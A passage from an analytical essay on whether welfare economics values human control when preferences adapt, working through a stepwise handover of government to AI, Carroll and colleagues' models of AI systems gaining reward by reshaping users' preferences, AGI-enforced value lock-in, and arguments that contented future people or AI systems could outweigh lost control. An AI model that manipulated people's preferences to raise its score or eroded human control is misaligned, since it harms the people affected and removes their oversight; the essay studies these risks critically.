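The last column gives the consumption that, with full control, would be just as good to someone with $b=1$. People accept all three deals and end up with 4.29 times their original consumption and an eighth of their control. This is equivalent to keeping full control with a 46% loss of consumption by their original preferences, but with a 3.3-fold rise by their final ones. If their tastes had stayed at $b=1$, they would have taken the first deal and turned down the second.

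The ranking $V$ is easy to find here. People accept a small change if $dc/c+b\,da/a$ is positive. Since $b=a$, the second term is just $da$, so

$$V=\ln c+a.$$

Larger steps also raise $V$ if people accept them, because $a_0\ln(a_1/a_0)$ is never more than $a_1-a_0$. Every accepted step therefore raises $V$, so the sequence can't cycle.

Losing all control lowers $V$ by only 1, so a 2.72-fold rise in consumption makes up for it, although no finite rise would do so under the original preferences. The same people would trade away nearly all their control for that 2.72-fold rise if they did it in small enough steps.

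People would need less compensation for giving up control if they gave it up in smaller steps. To go from full control to an eighth in one step, they would need an eightfold rise in consumption. In three halvings they would need a 3.4-fold rise, and in very small steps only a 2.4-fold rise. Whoever arranges the handover therefore has a reason to use very small steps, and $V$ values control by the compensation people would need in that case.

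The same result appears in von Weizsäcker's own example, where two goods are poor substitutes at given tastes but better ones once tastes have adjusted. Suppose someone has one unit of each good and cares about them equally. With the numbers he suggests, no amount of the first good could make up for losing half of the second by her starting preferences, but doubling the first good is enough by the fixed ranking.

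Still, $V$ has an attraction for a welfarist. Before people adapted, the earlier handover, with its fivefold rise in consumption, seemed as bad as halving consumption. Afterwards, it seemed as good as a nearly fourfold rise. Under $V$, it is as good as a 2.03-fold rise whenever it is evaluated, so a government gains nothing by waiting for people to adapt.

### Progress, or a way round a refusal?

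In *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, a comment on the theory, the economist Christoph Vanberg finds the Improvement Axiom plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano but less so for someone taking up alcohol or tobacco. Smokers' tastes also favour the status quo, and each cigarette may be an improvement by their tastes at the time. A person with $b=1$ who saw all three deals in advance would want to take the first and refuse the others. If she didn't trust herself to stop there, she should refuse the first as well. But under the axiom, she accepts all three.

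Vanberg also finds a missing step in the argument. The axiom concerns a choice between paths, but $V$ ranks where the paths end. Even if someone prefers an improving path to staying where she is, the path's end may not be better than its beginning, so the theory needs a further assumption to rank the end higher. A planner who made that assumption could conclude that a person who refuses to jump straight to the end is mistaken about her own interests, and push her, as a parent makes a child practise.

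That conclusion would be odd for von Weizsäcker, who defines liberty as having a choice that counts as justified simply because it is one's own. Vanberg points out that anyone who defines liberty this way doesn't need a single correct ranking, whether or not preferences adapt. On this view, the three deals are legitimate if people really chose each one, but the same outcome isn't legitimate if somebody imposes it in a single step.

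But von Weizsäcker accepts some changes that most people oppose. If preferences favour the status quo, people seldom regret a change they wanted beforehand, apart from honest mistakes. A majority would also reject many projects that it would approve of afterwards. He thinks a society that decided everything by majority vote would therefore stagnate. He praises entrepreneurs who go ahead anyway, like Steve Jobs at Apple, because they foresee how tastes will change. The fivefold handover in one jump would be such a project, since people would reject it with $b=1$ and be glad of it with $b=0.1$.

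Exactly reversing the handover is also a project of this kind. People who have adapted to AI government would see a return to the old world as a loss equivalent to three quarters of their consumption. Once they were used to governing themselves again, they would think it twice as good as life under AI government. Later approval therefore supports the handover and its reversal equally. $V$ is higher for the handover, at 1.71 against 1, but that is a reason to prefer it only for someone who accepts the step that Vanberg questions.

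New products also differ from new governments because people who dislike a phone needn't buy it. Von Weizsäcker accepts a project's consequences largely because free citizens bring them about by using rights that are compatible with everyone else's. He admits that monopolies break this condition and has doubts about social networks. A permanent handover would end most of the collective choice that was supposed to justify it. This seems to give his followers a better reason to resist the handover than anything in $V$ does.

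His remarks on path dependence support the same conclusion. If people's final position depends on their initial tastes, they can settle for one that is worse than another they could have reached by an improving sequence, because the first steps of that sequence would exceed their budget. Von Weizsäcker suspects that this is true of health care, where the British, the Germans and the Swiss each strongly prefer their own system. In the control example, people can get stuck in this way with no control at all. People with $a=0$ also have $b=0$, so they would pay nothing for an initial amount of control, though they would pay for more once they had some. Someone else would have to give them that initial amount, which would be impossible after a permanent handover.

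Von Weizsäcker uses the same idea to decide which advertising is legitimate. He sees no reason to treat the preferences people had before an advert as their true ones. He suggests objecting if the advert keeps people in a worse resting place that they would otherwise have left, as cigarette advertising may do. An AI company that persuaded citizens to give up all control in return for doubled consumption would plausibly fail this test, since $V$ falls from 1 to 0.69. If it offered tripled consumption, $V$ would rise to 1.10 and the company would pass. The test therefore still gives control only the little weight it has in $V$.

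The rise in consumption that makes up for lost control depends on how readily people adapt, and this is probably the most serious problem with using $V$ for control. Suppose that $b=a^k$, where a higher $k$ means that people stop caring about control more quickly as they lose it. The ranking becomes $\ln c+a^k/k$, and consumption must rise by a factor of $e^{1/k}$ to make up for losing all control. That factor is 7.4 when $k=\tfrac12$ but only 1.65 when $k=2$. Both groups start with $b=1$ and would give the same answers in a survey, but control counts for much less in the group that adapts more readily.

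For most goods this seems right, because people who quickly get used to a change don't lose much by it. When the good is control, though, critics worry about this pliability. Anyone who could make people more pliable would lower the value the theory places on their control, without changing anything they currently want. The theory takes the way people adapt as given, and in the 2013 version a person's tastes respond only to their own past consumption. But an AI system that talks to people every day might change how they adapt.

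### When an AI system can choose the preferences

Suppose an AI system scores the future by people's utility, using whatever value of $b$ they have at the time. If control is at 0.1, persuading them to lower $b$ from 1 to 0.1 raises the score as much as multiplying their consumption by 7.9 would, even if the system gives them nothing.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a general model of this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. At each moment, the world is in some state $s$ and a person is in some "cognitive state" $\theta$, which covers preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how they judge things. The AI's actions can change both. The reward function $R_\theta$ represents how a person in state $\theta$ would rate what happens. The standard model of a learning agent has only one reward function, but this one has a reward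 function for each $\theta$, so the designer has to decide which $\theta$ to use for the rating.

In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob now prefers never to see them, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he did become one, he would always want to see them. The original Bob rates the first exposure −100, and the changed Bob rates each later one +100. If the AI maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives in each round, and there are at least three rounds, its best policy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

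Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose, and find that each can go wrong.

| Objective | Which preferences count | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | It pays to make people easier to please, as with Bob |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Those the person has at the start | The AI may hold people to views they would have outgrown |
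| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help anyone grow beyond them, and may still influence people badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those of each moment, provided the AI leaves their natural course unchanged | Often the only permitted policy is to do nothing |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking only one step ahead | The AI is less capable and can still influence people, for example with clickbait |
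| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and pursuing it may lead people away from it |
| ParetoUD | All that the person could come to have, each of which must do at least as well as without the AI | Often the only permitted policy is to do nothing |

An AI that optimizes initial reward gains nothing by making people easier to please, but it can hold them to preferences they no longer have. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

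Changing how far ahead the AI plans doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues consider a simple case with two possible sets of preferences and no way back from the second to the first. They prove that if the second set would earn a higher average reward than anything possible with the first, an AI that plans far enough ahead and maximises real-time reward will always cause the switch. Planning only one step ahead removes some of the incentives to change preferences, but it also ignores long-run harms, such as users losing trust in a site full of clickbait.

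Carroll and colleagues assume the AI knows every preference a person could come to have and what would bring each one about, so none of these failures arises from misreading people. Because their examples are deliberately tiny, they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the mathematics doesn't separate good influence from bad. If Bob were a reluctant child and the conspiracy theories were piano lessons he would come to love, influencing him would seem to be the better choice, even with the same numbers.

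The myopic objective would produce the three deals for control. An AI that always chose what people currently prefer would carry out the entire handover of control without planning to change anyone's mind, so systems that plan to manipulate people are only part of the problem.

ParetoUD would be much stricter. If people could come to have any $b$ between 0.1 and 1, it would allow control to fall to 0.1 only if consumption rose at least tenfold, because the change must satisfy people with $b=1$. Under $V$, with $b=a$, a 2.5-fold rise would be enough. But if the AI could also get people to care twice as much about control, so that $b=2$ became possible, ParetoUD would require a hundredfold rise. It can therefore block a change because of preferences that nobody has and perhaps nobody ever will.

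### Constraints on influence, and agency as a separate goal

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that people in their model can't directly express a preference about how an AI influences them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build a framework around preferences of that kind. They regard influence as normal and unavoidable, and think ParetoUD would recommend doing nothing in most real cases. In their framework, the AI maximises its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only by means that satisfy five constraints, which they call meta-preferences:

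1. The AI must not set a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values too much against one another.
2. The person must endorse the result when looking back on it.
3. The AI may not move preferences too far from where they would have gone under some baseline.
4. The AI must not make the beliefs behind a person's preferences less accurate.
5. When the AI is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

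The handover by instalments could satisfy the first, second and fourth constraints. By the end, people needn't be torn, or mistaken about any fact, and with $b=0.125$ they think they got a very good deal. Only the third and fifth would clearly obstruct it.

For the third, Kanwal and Tran measure the distance $\Delta_t$ between a person's expected preferences at time $t$ and what they would have been under the baseline. They require that

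$$\sum_{t}\Delta_t\leq B\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_t\leq\delta_{\max}\ \text{ for every } t.$$

They describe the second condition as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits how far preferences can be from the baseline at any time. This matters for control because, if the baseline keeps $b$ at 1 and $\delta_{\max}$ is 0.1, $b$ can never fall below 0.9, and the handover stops almost at once. A true speed limit alone would only make the AI take smaller steps, and people give up control for less in return when the steps are small.

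The baseline is hard to choose. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that values change anyway through cultural drift, new generations and sudden shocks. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison might sometimes be minimal intervention and sometimes, for a teaching system, a human tutor. They admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. They also give no exact formula for the fifth constraint.

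The meta-preferences are Kanwal and Tran's own proposal, and they say others are possible. If people do want limits on how AI changes them, a welfarist can count that preference like any other, without adding an agency term. But the preference may fade along with $b$. If designers keep the limits after people stop wanting them, they are in effect adding an agency term.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that designers should explicitly make preserving human agency a separate goal for AI systems, set in advance, even at some economic cost. They expect the reply that a sensible request, such as one to cure cancer, already implies that the AI shouldn't take power away from people. They answer that the AI can change what people intend, so people's intentions can't protect them.

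People might not notice that an AI had changed their preferences. Mitelut and colleagues draw on research suggesting that we feel in control when the outcome of an action matches what we expected or intended. Someone who achieves a goal that an AI planted may therefore feel just as much in control as before.

In simulations by Mitelut and colleagues, simple learning systems recommend actions to a person without lying or coercing. Small random biases in the recommendations can grow until they narrow what the person does. When the system can also affect the person's values, it can change them drastically even if its influence is ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on them. The simulations show that this drift is possible in a simplified model, but they can't establish the much stronger claim that AI systems built to follow human intentions will necessarily converge on reducing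 human agency. Mitelut and colleagues also want AI systems to take over more of the job of judging whether an action preserves human agency, which is hard to reconcile with keeping humans in charge.

Giving control a separate weight wouldn't be enough to stop manipulation. Adding a term $\alpha\ln a$ to the score that the AI maximises gives it more reason to leave people in control. But if control is at 0.1, lowering $b$ from 1 to 0.1 still raises the score by exactly as much as before. To remove that incentive, the designer has to either limit influence over values directly, as Mitelut and colleagues do with a hard cap in their simulation, or stop using the altered preferences to calculate the score.

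A welfarist can do the second of these without an agency term, by judging the future according to the preferences people had before the AI began to affect them. This is the initial-reward objective, so it could hold people to views they would have outgrown. It also works only for people who had preferences before the AI arrived.

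## People not yet born whose preferences are shaped in advance

Someone born thirty years after a handover to AI has no earlier preferences for a welfarist to use. In the running example, adults gave control a weight of $b=1$ before they lost it and $b=0.1$ after they got used to the loss, so an economist could compare the two weights and argue about which to use. A child who grows up under AI government may have $b=0.1$ from the start.

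She can't pay to prevent the handover either. Economists could try to guess what she would pay, but that depends on the preferences she will have, which depend on whether the handover goes ahead.

Suppose AI systems teach and look after a child born after the handover, and do it well. By her own preferences, as by those of adapted adults, her life is as good as one with full control and nearly four times the old consumption. Her children will feel the same way. Every survey will show that people consider the handover a success, but it would show this however much control really mattered, because the handover also shaped the respondents' preferences.

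Ruan argues that the more power an AI system has over how preferences form, the more an evaluator should require beyond satisfied customers. These requirements include endorsement on reflection, disclosure, the ability to contest and reverse what the system does, and independent measures of well-being. The child will probably endorse her life on reflection, so an evaluator would learn little from that test. An independent measure could be more informative, but only if it draws on some idea of what is good for her besides what she wants.

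The objection that somebody else shaped a person's preferences isn't enough, because it also applies to children whose schools teach them to value self-government.

### People who would not otherwise exist

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that who gets born depends on which couples meet and when they conceive. Large policies change both. He asked how many of us could truly say that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. A handover to AI would change where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a century or two, perhaps nobody alive would have existed without it.

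This creates what Parfit called the non-identity problem. If those people have lives worth living, the handover hasn't made them worse off, because without it they would never have lived, so it is hard to say whom it harmed. The same difficulty arises in climate policy. *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (Institute for Futures Studies, 2021) notes that our choices there also determine who will exist and how many people there will be.

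Welfarists can't use the Pareto principle here because it can't rank two worlds if hardly anyone lives in both. Kaplow and Shavell's proof assumed that everyone's preferences were fixed, but in this case even the set of people changes.

It doesn't follow that welfarism fails or that we need an agency term. Parfit thought that if the same number of people would live in either of two possible societies, the one whose people are worse off is worse. A welfarist can accept that, since it still ranks societies by how well off people are. But the economist has to compare a citizen who has full control and wants it with a different citizen who has little control and doesn't mind. Each citizen's preferences rank the options for that citizen, and they don't show which of the two has the better life. The economist needs some other scale to compare them, and choosing what to include in that scale reopens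 the dispute about how much control matters.

Changing the timing separates the two difficulties. A baby conceived just before the handover will exist whether or not it happens, so the non-identity problem doesn't arise for her. But she has no political preferences yet. Her upbringing will determine whether, as an adult, she would give up 90% of her consumption for full control or 21%, and she would probably be glad of either upbringing. Parents often face smaller versions of this choice. They usually ask what would be good for the child, which is a different question from what she will end up wanting.

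### What's wrong with plastic trees?

Lawyers, philosophers and economists had a similar argument about nature fifty years ago. Los Angeles County had put more than 900 plastic trees and shrubs along the middle of a boulevard because a new culvert had left too little soil for real ones. In "What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?" (*Science*, 1973), Martin Krieger argued that people learn to want rare environments, so public policy could guide them to want environments that are cheap to provide. He wrote that plastic trees could "give most people the feeling that they are experiencing nature".

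Krieger also thought that advertising could teach people to value wilderness. If people learned to prefer real trees this way, it is hard to call that their true preference and a preference for plastic trees a distortion.

The legal scholar Laurence Tribe replied in *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees*, first published in 1974. Tribe conceded that cost-benefit analysis can, in principle, include natural beauty, fairness and other things without a market price. He also conceded that it can allow for limits on what people will trade. Most people, for example, wouldn't give up the air they need to breathe for any amount of permission to pollute.

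Tribe's deeper worry was that large environmental choices shape people's values as well as serving them. If, after people had received suitable "education", analysts could find no human want that real trees would serve better, they would have to recommend plastic. Tribe thought we should still ask whether we want our children and their children to live in a plastic world "and enjoy" it. The case is difficult because they would enjoy it. If they were going to hate plastic trees, planners would already have a reason to plant real ones.

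Tribe wanted the law to recognise rights in natural objects, as part of working out what we owe to each other and to the world. He also worried that people who restate a duty as a preference would gradually lose their sense of the duty. For example, someone who feels that strip-mining a valley would be wrong might learn to argue in court only that future hikers will miss it. People who defend self-government by citing what voters would pay for it might lose their sense of duty towards it in the same way. Tribe's claim is psychological, though, and he supports it with an illustration rather than data.

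On the other side of the debate, the philosopher Mark Sagoff (1974) describes L. D. Beachene of Oklahoma City, who spent \$7,000 on artificial turf and shrubs. The neighbours thought he was crazy until a drought ruined every lawn but his. Legal Planet's *Plastic Trees Revisited* (2009) describes the issue between Tribe and Sagoff as whether we should preserve nature only for its use to humans. Critics of the AI models need only a weaker claim than Tribe's, because control might be valuable *for people* in a way that a canyon's right to be left alone is not, so they can want an agency term without believing that trees have rights.

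Replacing nature may also harm people in ways they don't notice. In *The human relation with nature and technological nature*, Kahn, Severson and Ruckert (2009) think that webcams, robot animals and virtual landscapes may be better than no nature, but that replacing real nature with them matters for people's physical and psychological well-being. They also worry that each generation will treat the nature it grew up with as normal. A welfarist can address such harms by measuring people's health as well as asking them what they want. It is much less clear what to measure in people who have never had a say in government.

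Economists mostly treated the subject as a problem of not knowing future tastes. In "Conservation Reconsidered" (1967), John Krutilla argued that technology keeps making manufactured goods cheaper but can't produce another Grand Canyon, so wild places would probably become more valuable. Robert Solow, in a 1991 lecture on sustainability, said that because we don't know what later generations will like, we owe them the general capacity to be as well off as we are, not any particular thing.

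Solow's rule is sensible when tastes are unknown, but it has an odd result when someone can choose them. With logarithmic utility, people with $b=1$ need ten times today's consumption to be as well off with a tenth of today's control. People with $b=0.1$ need only 26% more, and people with $b=0$ need nothing extra. If being well off means having one's preferences satisfied, we could meet our obligations to our grandchildren with the fewest resources by raising them not to care about control.

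### How values could become permanent

Parents and governments have always tried to pass on their values, with mixed success. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that this is because rulers die, and because they can't determine exactly what the next generation will want or build institutions that will reliably pursue their goals after they are gone. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, might remove those limits.

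MacAskill draws on "AGI and Lock-in" by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. "AGI and Lock-in" defines a feature of the world as locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was really uncertain beforehand and much less uncertain afterwards. It also outlines how a government that dominates the world could preserve a constitution indefinitely. The government would train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and would make every police and military robot obey the constitution and prevent anyone from building robots that don't. It would store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single disaster could destroy it. When later versions had learned and changed, the government would reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

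A ruler could also avoid dying. MacAskill imagines Stalin training a close imitation of himself and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. A less conspicuous way to keep power is to design the population. After AGI, most new beings will probably be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents might eventually be able to choose their children's. MacAskill thinks it's much more likely that a dictatorship's subjects would support it because someone had designed them to than that they would secretly hate it, as people tend to picture. The regime wouldn't even need to spy on them. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the phrase "desired dystopia" for a world that people want even though it falls far short of what they could have had.

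Max Planck suggested that science advances mainly because older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works similarly, then even without a dictator, well-meaning parents could stop it by making sure their children shared their morals.

These scenarios assume that people will be able to give an AGI exactly the goals they want and keep those goals fixed for a very long time, which is far beyond current methods. MacAskill isn't confident that they will happen. He estimates, by judgement rather than from a model, that the expected variance in how good the future will be falls by about a third this century. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025) similarly treats it as a tail risk that AGI will concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions.

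### Lock-in that nobody intends

Values might also get stuck because people and AI systems keep learning from each other. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people estimating some quantity. Each person makes noisy observations and also asks an AI, whose answer is based on everyone's beliefs. People treat that answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the AI, so they count their own beliefs twice.

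Let $N-1$ be the number of people, $\lambda_1$ the AI's trust in each person and $\lambda_2$ each person's trust in the AI. The group is certain to settle on a false answer if

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2>1.$$

With 100 people, this happens once both levels of trust are above 0.1, where 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Each new observation adds a fixed amount of confidence, but confidence passed around the loop multiplies, so later observations never correct the random errors from the first few rounds. Having millions of people would make the condition easier to meet if trust stayed the same, but Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to put less trust in each source as groups get larger.

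They then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, playing people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had pooled their views. On all four topics, opinions ended bunched near one extreme. But the simulated people never received outside evidence, and copies of one language model may agree with each other more readily than people do.

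The real-world data are more mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year, measuring how varied users' messages were when they touched on morality, politics or religion. Variety fell over time among people talking to GPT-4 but rose among those talking to GPT-3.5. It also turned downwards at all three model updates with enough data to check. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety declined after updates, but only two declines were statistically significant.

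Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. People could also write about fewer subjects without becoming harder to persuade. The study gives some reason to think the loop exists, but doesn't show that the loop locks anything in.

Personal assistants could hold people back in a different way, by remembering who they used to be. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, three Google DeepMind researchers describe each user's values $V$, the assistant's picture of those values $M$, and the values $E$ that would best suit current conditions. For one user, ignoring friends and random changes,

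$$\dot V=\alpha(M-V)+w(E-V),\qquad \dot M=\lambda(V-M).$$

Here $\alpha$ is how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its picture of them, $w$ is how quickly the user learns from experience, and $\lambda$ is how quickly the assistant updates. If conditions drift at a steady speed $v$, the user's values end up behind by

$$\frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda w}\,v.$$

With the default settings of $\alpha=\lambda=0.1$ and $w=0.05$, the lag is twice what it would be if the assistant had no influence, and with $\alpha=0.5$ it is six times that baseline. The gap between the user and the assistant is always $v/\lambda$, however strong the assistant's influence is. The user sees an assistant that understands them well, so they have no reason to stop using it, even as both fall further behind.

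The assistant's influence delays the user's adjustment but does not cause permanent lock-in. After a single sudden change in conditions, the equations imply that the user's remaining gap eventually halves about every 14 steps without that influence, every 32 steps with $\alpha=0.1$ and every 89 steps with $\alpha=0.5$.

The model is also awkward for anyone worried about control, because it measures how well people are doing by how well their values fit their surroundings. Once AI systems run the government, people no longer benefit from wanting a say in it, so $E$ would give that wish little weight. People would then score higher the sooner they lost interest in politics, and an assistant that kept reminding them how much they used to care would lower their score.

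*Position* (2026) describes a slower process, in which values and institutions sustain each other. Italian cities that governed themselves in the Middle Ages still have more civic capital than other Italian cities, despite centuries of changing regimes. AI that faithfully serves people's current preferences would strengthen whichever values they already have. In a country that prizes self-government, this might protect human control, but once people had handed over control, it would make control harder to recover.

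*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, is more optimistic. It argues that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly, so everyone else, including later generations, will copy those who are flourishing. This answers worries about addictive apps well, but it is weaker in the disputed case, where a contented citizen with five times our consumption would look like someone to copy. The notes also argue that people could respond to problems as they appear, and that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be an improvement, given how selfish and incompetent humans often are. Their guess is that, if AI is aligned, a few humans taking nearly all power is ten times more likely than all humans losing it.

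### Counting what people want now for those who come later

A welfarist can reply that people alive today also have preferences about the future. Many want their grandchildren to run their own affairs, and would give something up to make sure of it. These preferences can count against the handover without a separate term for agency.

How much people not yet born count depends partly on the discount rate. At 2% a year, a permanent loss that begins in a hundred years has 13.5% of the weight of the same loss beginning now, and at 4% it has 1.8%. Many philosophers and some economists think it is wrong to give people's well-being less weight just because they live later.

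Without discounting, however, future people's contentment also counts in full, and there may be very many of them. Suppose ten generations, each as large as ours, live under AI government with $b=0.1$. If we can compare their utility with ours, each person gains about 1.38 units relative to life today. To outweigh their combined gain, everyone alive now would have to mind the handover as much as losing all but a millionth of their consumption, and although people care about their descendants' freedom, they surely don't care that much.

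People also have meddling preferences about their descendants, such as wanting them to keep the family religion or marry within it. An economist in 1850 who counted voters' wishes for the next century would have found that many voters opposed letting women vote. A welfarist who gives such wishes enough weight to protect later people's control also gives them enough weight to remove it. MacAskill's well-meaning parents, who design their children to share their morals, act on this kind of preference.

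The obvious solution is to count only wishes that would leave later people free to decide for themselves. I think most people would find this filter attractive, but it needs a justification. Harsanyi excluded malicious preferences on moral grounds, and a welfarist might exclude meddling ones in the same way. But a welfarist who excludes them because later people ought to govern themselves is giving people's control over their own lives a special standing that doesn't come from anyone's preferences.

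### Keeping the choice open

Perhaps the welfarist can avoid deciding what future people should want by leaving the decision to them. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed projects that can't be undone, such as damming a valley. If a planner will learn more about the dam's value later, keeping the valley has an extra benefit, because the new information is useful only if the planner can still choose. This is true even for a planner who doesn't mind risk.

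The argument applies easily to control. Suppose people who have lived with AI government are equally likely to have $b=1$ or $b=0.1$, and we will learn which in ten years. The table shows total undiscounted utility per person over a century, relative to staying as we are.

| Policy | First decade | Next nine decades | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep human control for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hand over permanently now | 0.34 | 3.09 | 3.43 |
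| Wait ten years, then decide | 0 | 6.21 | 6.21 |
| Hand over now, reverse if $b=1$ | 0.34 | 6.21 | 6.55 |

A permanent handover beats permanent human control on average, but a handover that people can reverse is worth nearly twice as much. Even doing nothing for ten years is much better than making an irreversible decision now. On these figures, a welfarist with no special attachment to human control can still have a strong reason to prefer a reversible handover.

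This seems to me the best welfarist answer for future people, though it protects control only as a means and gives no reason to keep the option once the uncertainty is gone. It also counts against a permanent ban on AI government, which would close off a choice too. The control that people need to keep might be very limited, perhaps a referendum every thirty years and the power to carry out the result.

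Arrow and Fisher also assumed that the information would arrive whatever the planner did. If the handover itself produces a generation with $b=0.1$, there is nothing to learn by waiting. Both kinds of handover then score 13.8, because nobody will ever want to reverse the decision. The option to reverse it therefore has no value in exactly the case that worries the critics. A welfarist can object that a preference the handover has produced isn't really information about what is good for people. That seems right, but it means relying on idealised preferences again, and a child who has never known anything else gives us even less evidence of those than an adapted adult does.

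The argument still gives a planner a reason not to shape children's preferences. If we are unsure how much control matters, the views of people who grow up free to make up their own minds are some of the best evidence we could get, and designing those views would destroy it. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep our options open. A handover that ended automatically unless each new generation renewed it would be one example. It would do much more good if AI systems didn't also shape each generation's views by writing the school curriculum.

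### Does creating contented people do any good?

Some welfarists might count every satisfied preference, wherever it came from. Amy, the tennis player whose parents forced her to practise, really does love the game, so her preference would count. This view is consistent and doesn't require sorting good upbringings from bad ones. But it lets a planner raise the score by making the next generation easy to satisfy, just as an AI system could with adults. With $a$ below 1, the best choice of $b$ is zero.

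Fehige (1998) denies in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* that creating satisfied preferences does any good. Suppose we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red, and then give Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. She now has one more satisfied preference, but it would be strange to say that we had done her a favour. Fehige's view, antifrustrationism, is that having a preference and satisfying it is exactly as good as never having had the preference, while having a frustrated preference is worse.

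On Fehige's view, creating people and giving them what they want makes the world no better than it would have been without them. This is a problem for anyone who defends AI government by pointing to the billions of happy people it will produce.

It doesn't help the critics much, though. Ten people under self-government might each have ten preferences, two of them frustrated because democracies are slow and half the voters lose. Under AI government, ten different people might never form those two preferences and have the other eight satisfied.

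| World | Satisfied | Frustrated | Satisfied minus frustrated | Frustrated only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-government | 80 | 20 | 60 | −20 |
| AI government | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Nobody exists | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AI government scores higher than self-government whether satisfied preferences count as good or, as antifrustrationism holds, only frustrated preferences count as bad. Under antifrustrationism, a planner gets no credit for creating contented people, but still gets credit for making sure that people never want what they can't have.

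The last row shows why few people accept the view. An empty world has no frustrated preferences, so on this view it is as good as any possible world and better than every real one. Painless human extinction would therefore be an improvement. A guide to the literature from the Center on Long-Term Risk names Gustaf Arrhenius, Jesper Ryberg, Sven Danielsson and Nils Holtug as Fehige's most interesting critics. There are related views about suffering, and Ajantaival (2024) asks in *Minimalist Axiologies* whether creating other things can ever counterbalance it.

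One can keep the lesson of Kate's pill without going that far. Perhaps a satisfied preference adds value only when its object is worth wanting, or when having it makes the person's life go better in some other way. Either would explain why learning to love tennis is good for someone and learning to want a red tree isn't. But both require a view about what is worth wanting. Someone who thinks running one's own society is worth wanting will see a loss in the life of a contented citizen who has never wanted to run it.

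### When the satisfied preferences belong to AI systems

If satisfied preferences count wherever they come from, they may not have to be human. Some preference utilitarians argue that a flourishing AI civilisation could be a good outcome even if humans had lost most of their power. Aristocrats lost influence during the industrial revolution, but few people now regret it, because many aristocrats stayed comfortable and nearly everybody else gained. Humans might likewise live comfortably off their property, protected by law, while AI systems pursued their own goals.

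The welfarist reply still counts people's preferences for control, but it now adds them to the preferences of AI systems, which can outweigh them. With $b=1$, the handover lowers each human's utility by about 0.69 units, so if eight billion AI systems each gained 0.7 units, their total gain would exceed the loss to all eight billion people. This happens even though no one's preferences are defective and the calculation includes control.

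Whether AI systems have preferences that count in this way is a separate question. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that their preferences are only acquired. Training rewards them for meeting users' expectations, so they can imitate human value judgements very well without having values of their own. That may be true of current systems, but the argument relies too heavily on their preferences being acquired, since people also acquire many of their preferences from others. The more important question is probably whether anything an AI system experiences is good or bad for it, and nobody knows how to settle that.

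Fehige's distinction is useful here even to people who reject his conclusion about empty worlds. If AI systems with preferences already exist, frustrating those preferences may be bad, and humans who want to stay in charge have to take that into account. Building billions of new systems in order to satisfy their preferences is different, and much closer to giving Kate the pill. An AI developer could make the systems want whatever was easiest to provide and then copy them as many times as the hardware allowed. Whoever decided how many to build and what they should want would then also have decided whether human control was worth keeping.

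## Experiments and surveys on what people will pay for control

Every value of $b$ so far has been invented. Welfarists need real ones, because they claim that the value of control already shows in what people would give up to keep it. People may want control because they expect better results when they decide for themselves, or because they care about deciding even when the results would be the same. Only the second reason applies in the disputed case, where AI governs at least as well as people would.

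Everyday choices rarely reveal whether people value control for itself or for its results. Someone who won't use a self-driving car may enjoy driving or may expect the car to crash. Economists have therefore designed experiments that let them work out what people expected to earn and see whether they gave up some of it to stay in control.

### Paying to decide

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, had students in Zurich play a game in pairs. One player, the principal, starts with the right to run a project but can hand it to the other, the agent. Whoever runs the project chooses how much effort to put in, and more effort costs more money but makes success more likely. The principal states the minimum effort the agent would have to put in for the principal to give up control. The principal should then be indifferent between two gambles: keeping control,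 and handing it to an agent who puts in exactly that minimum.

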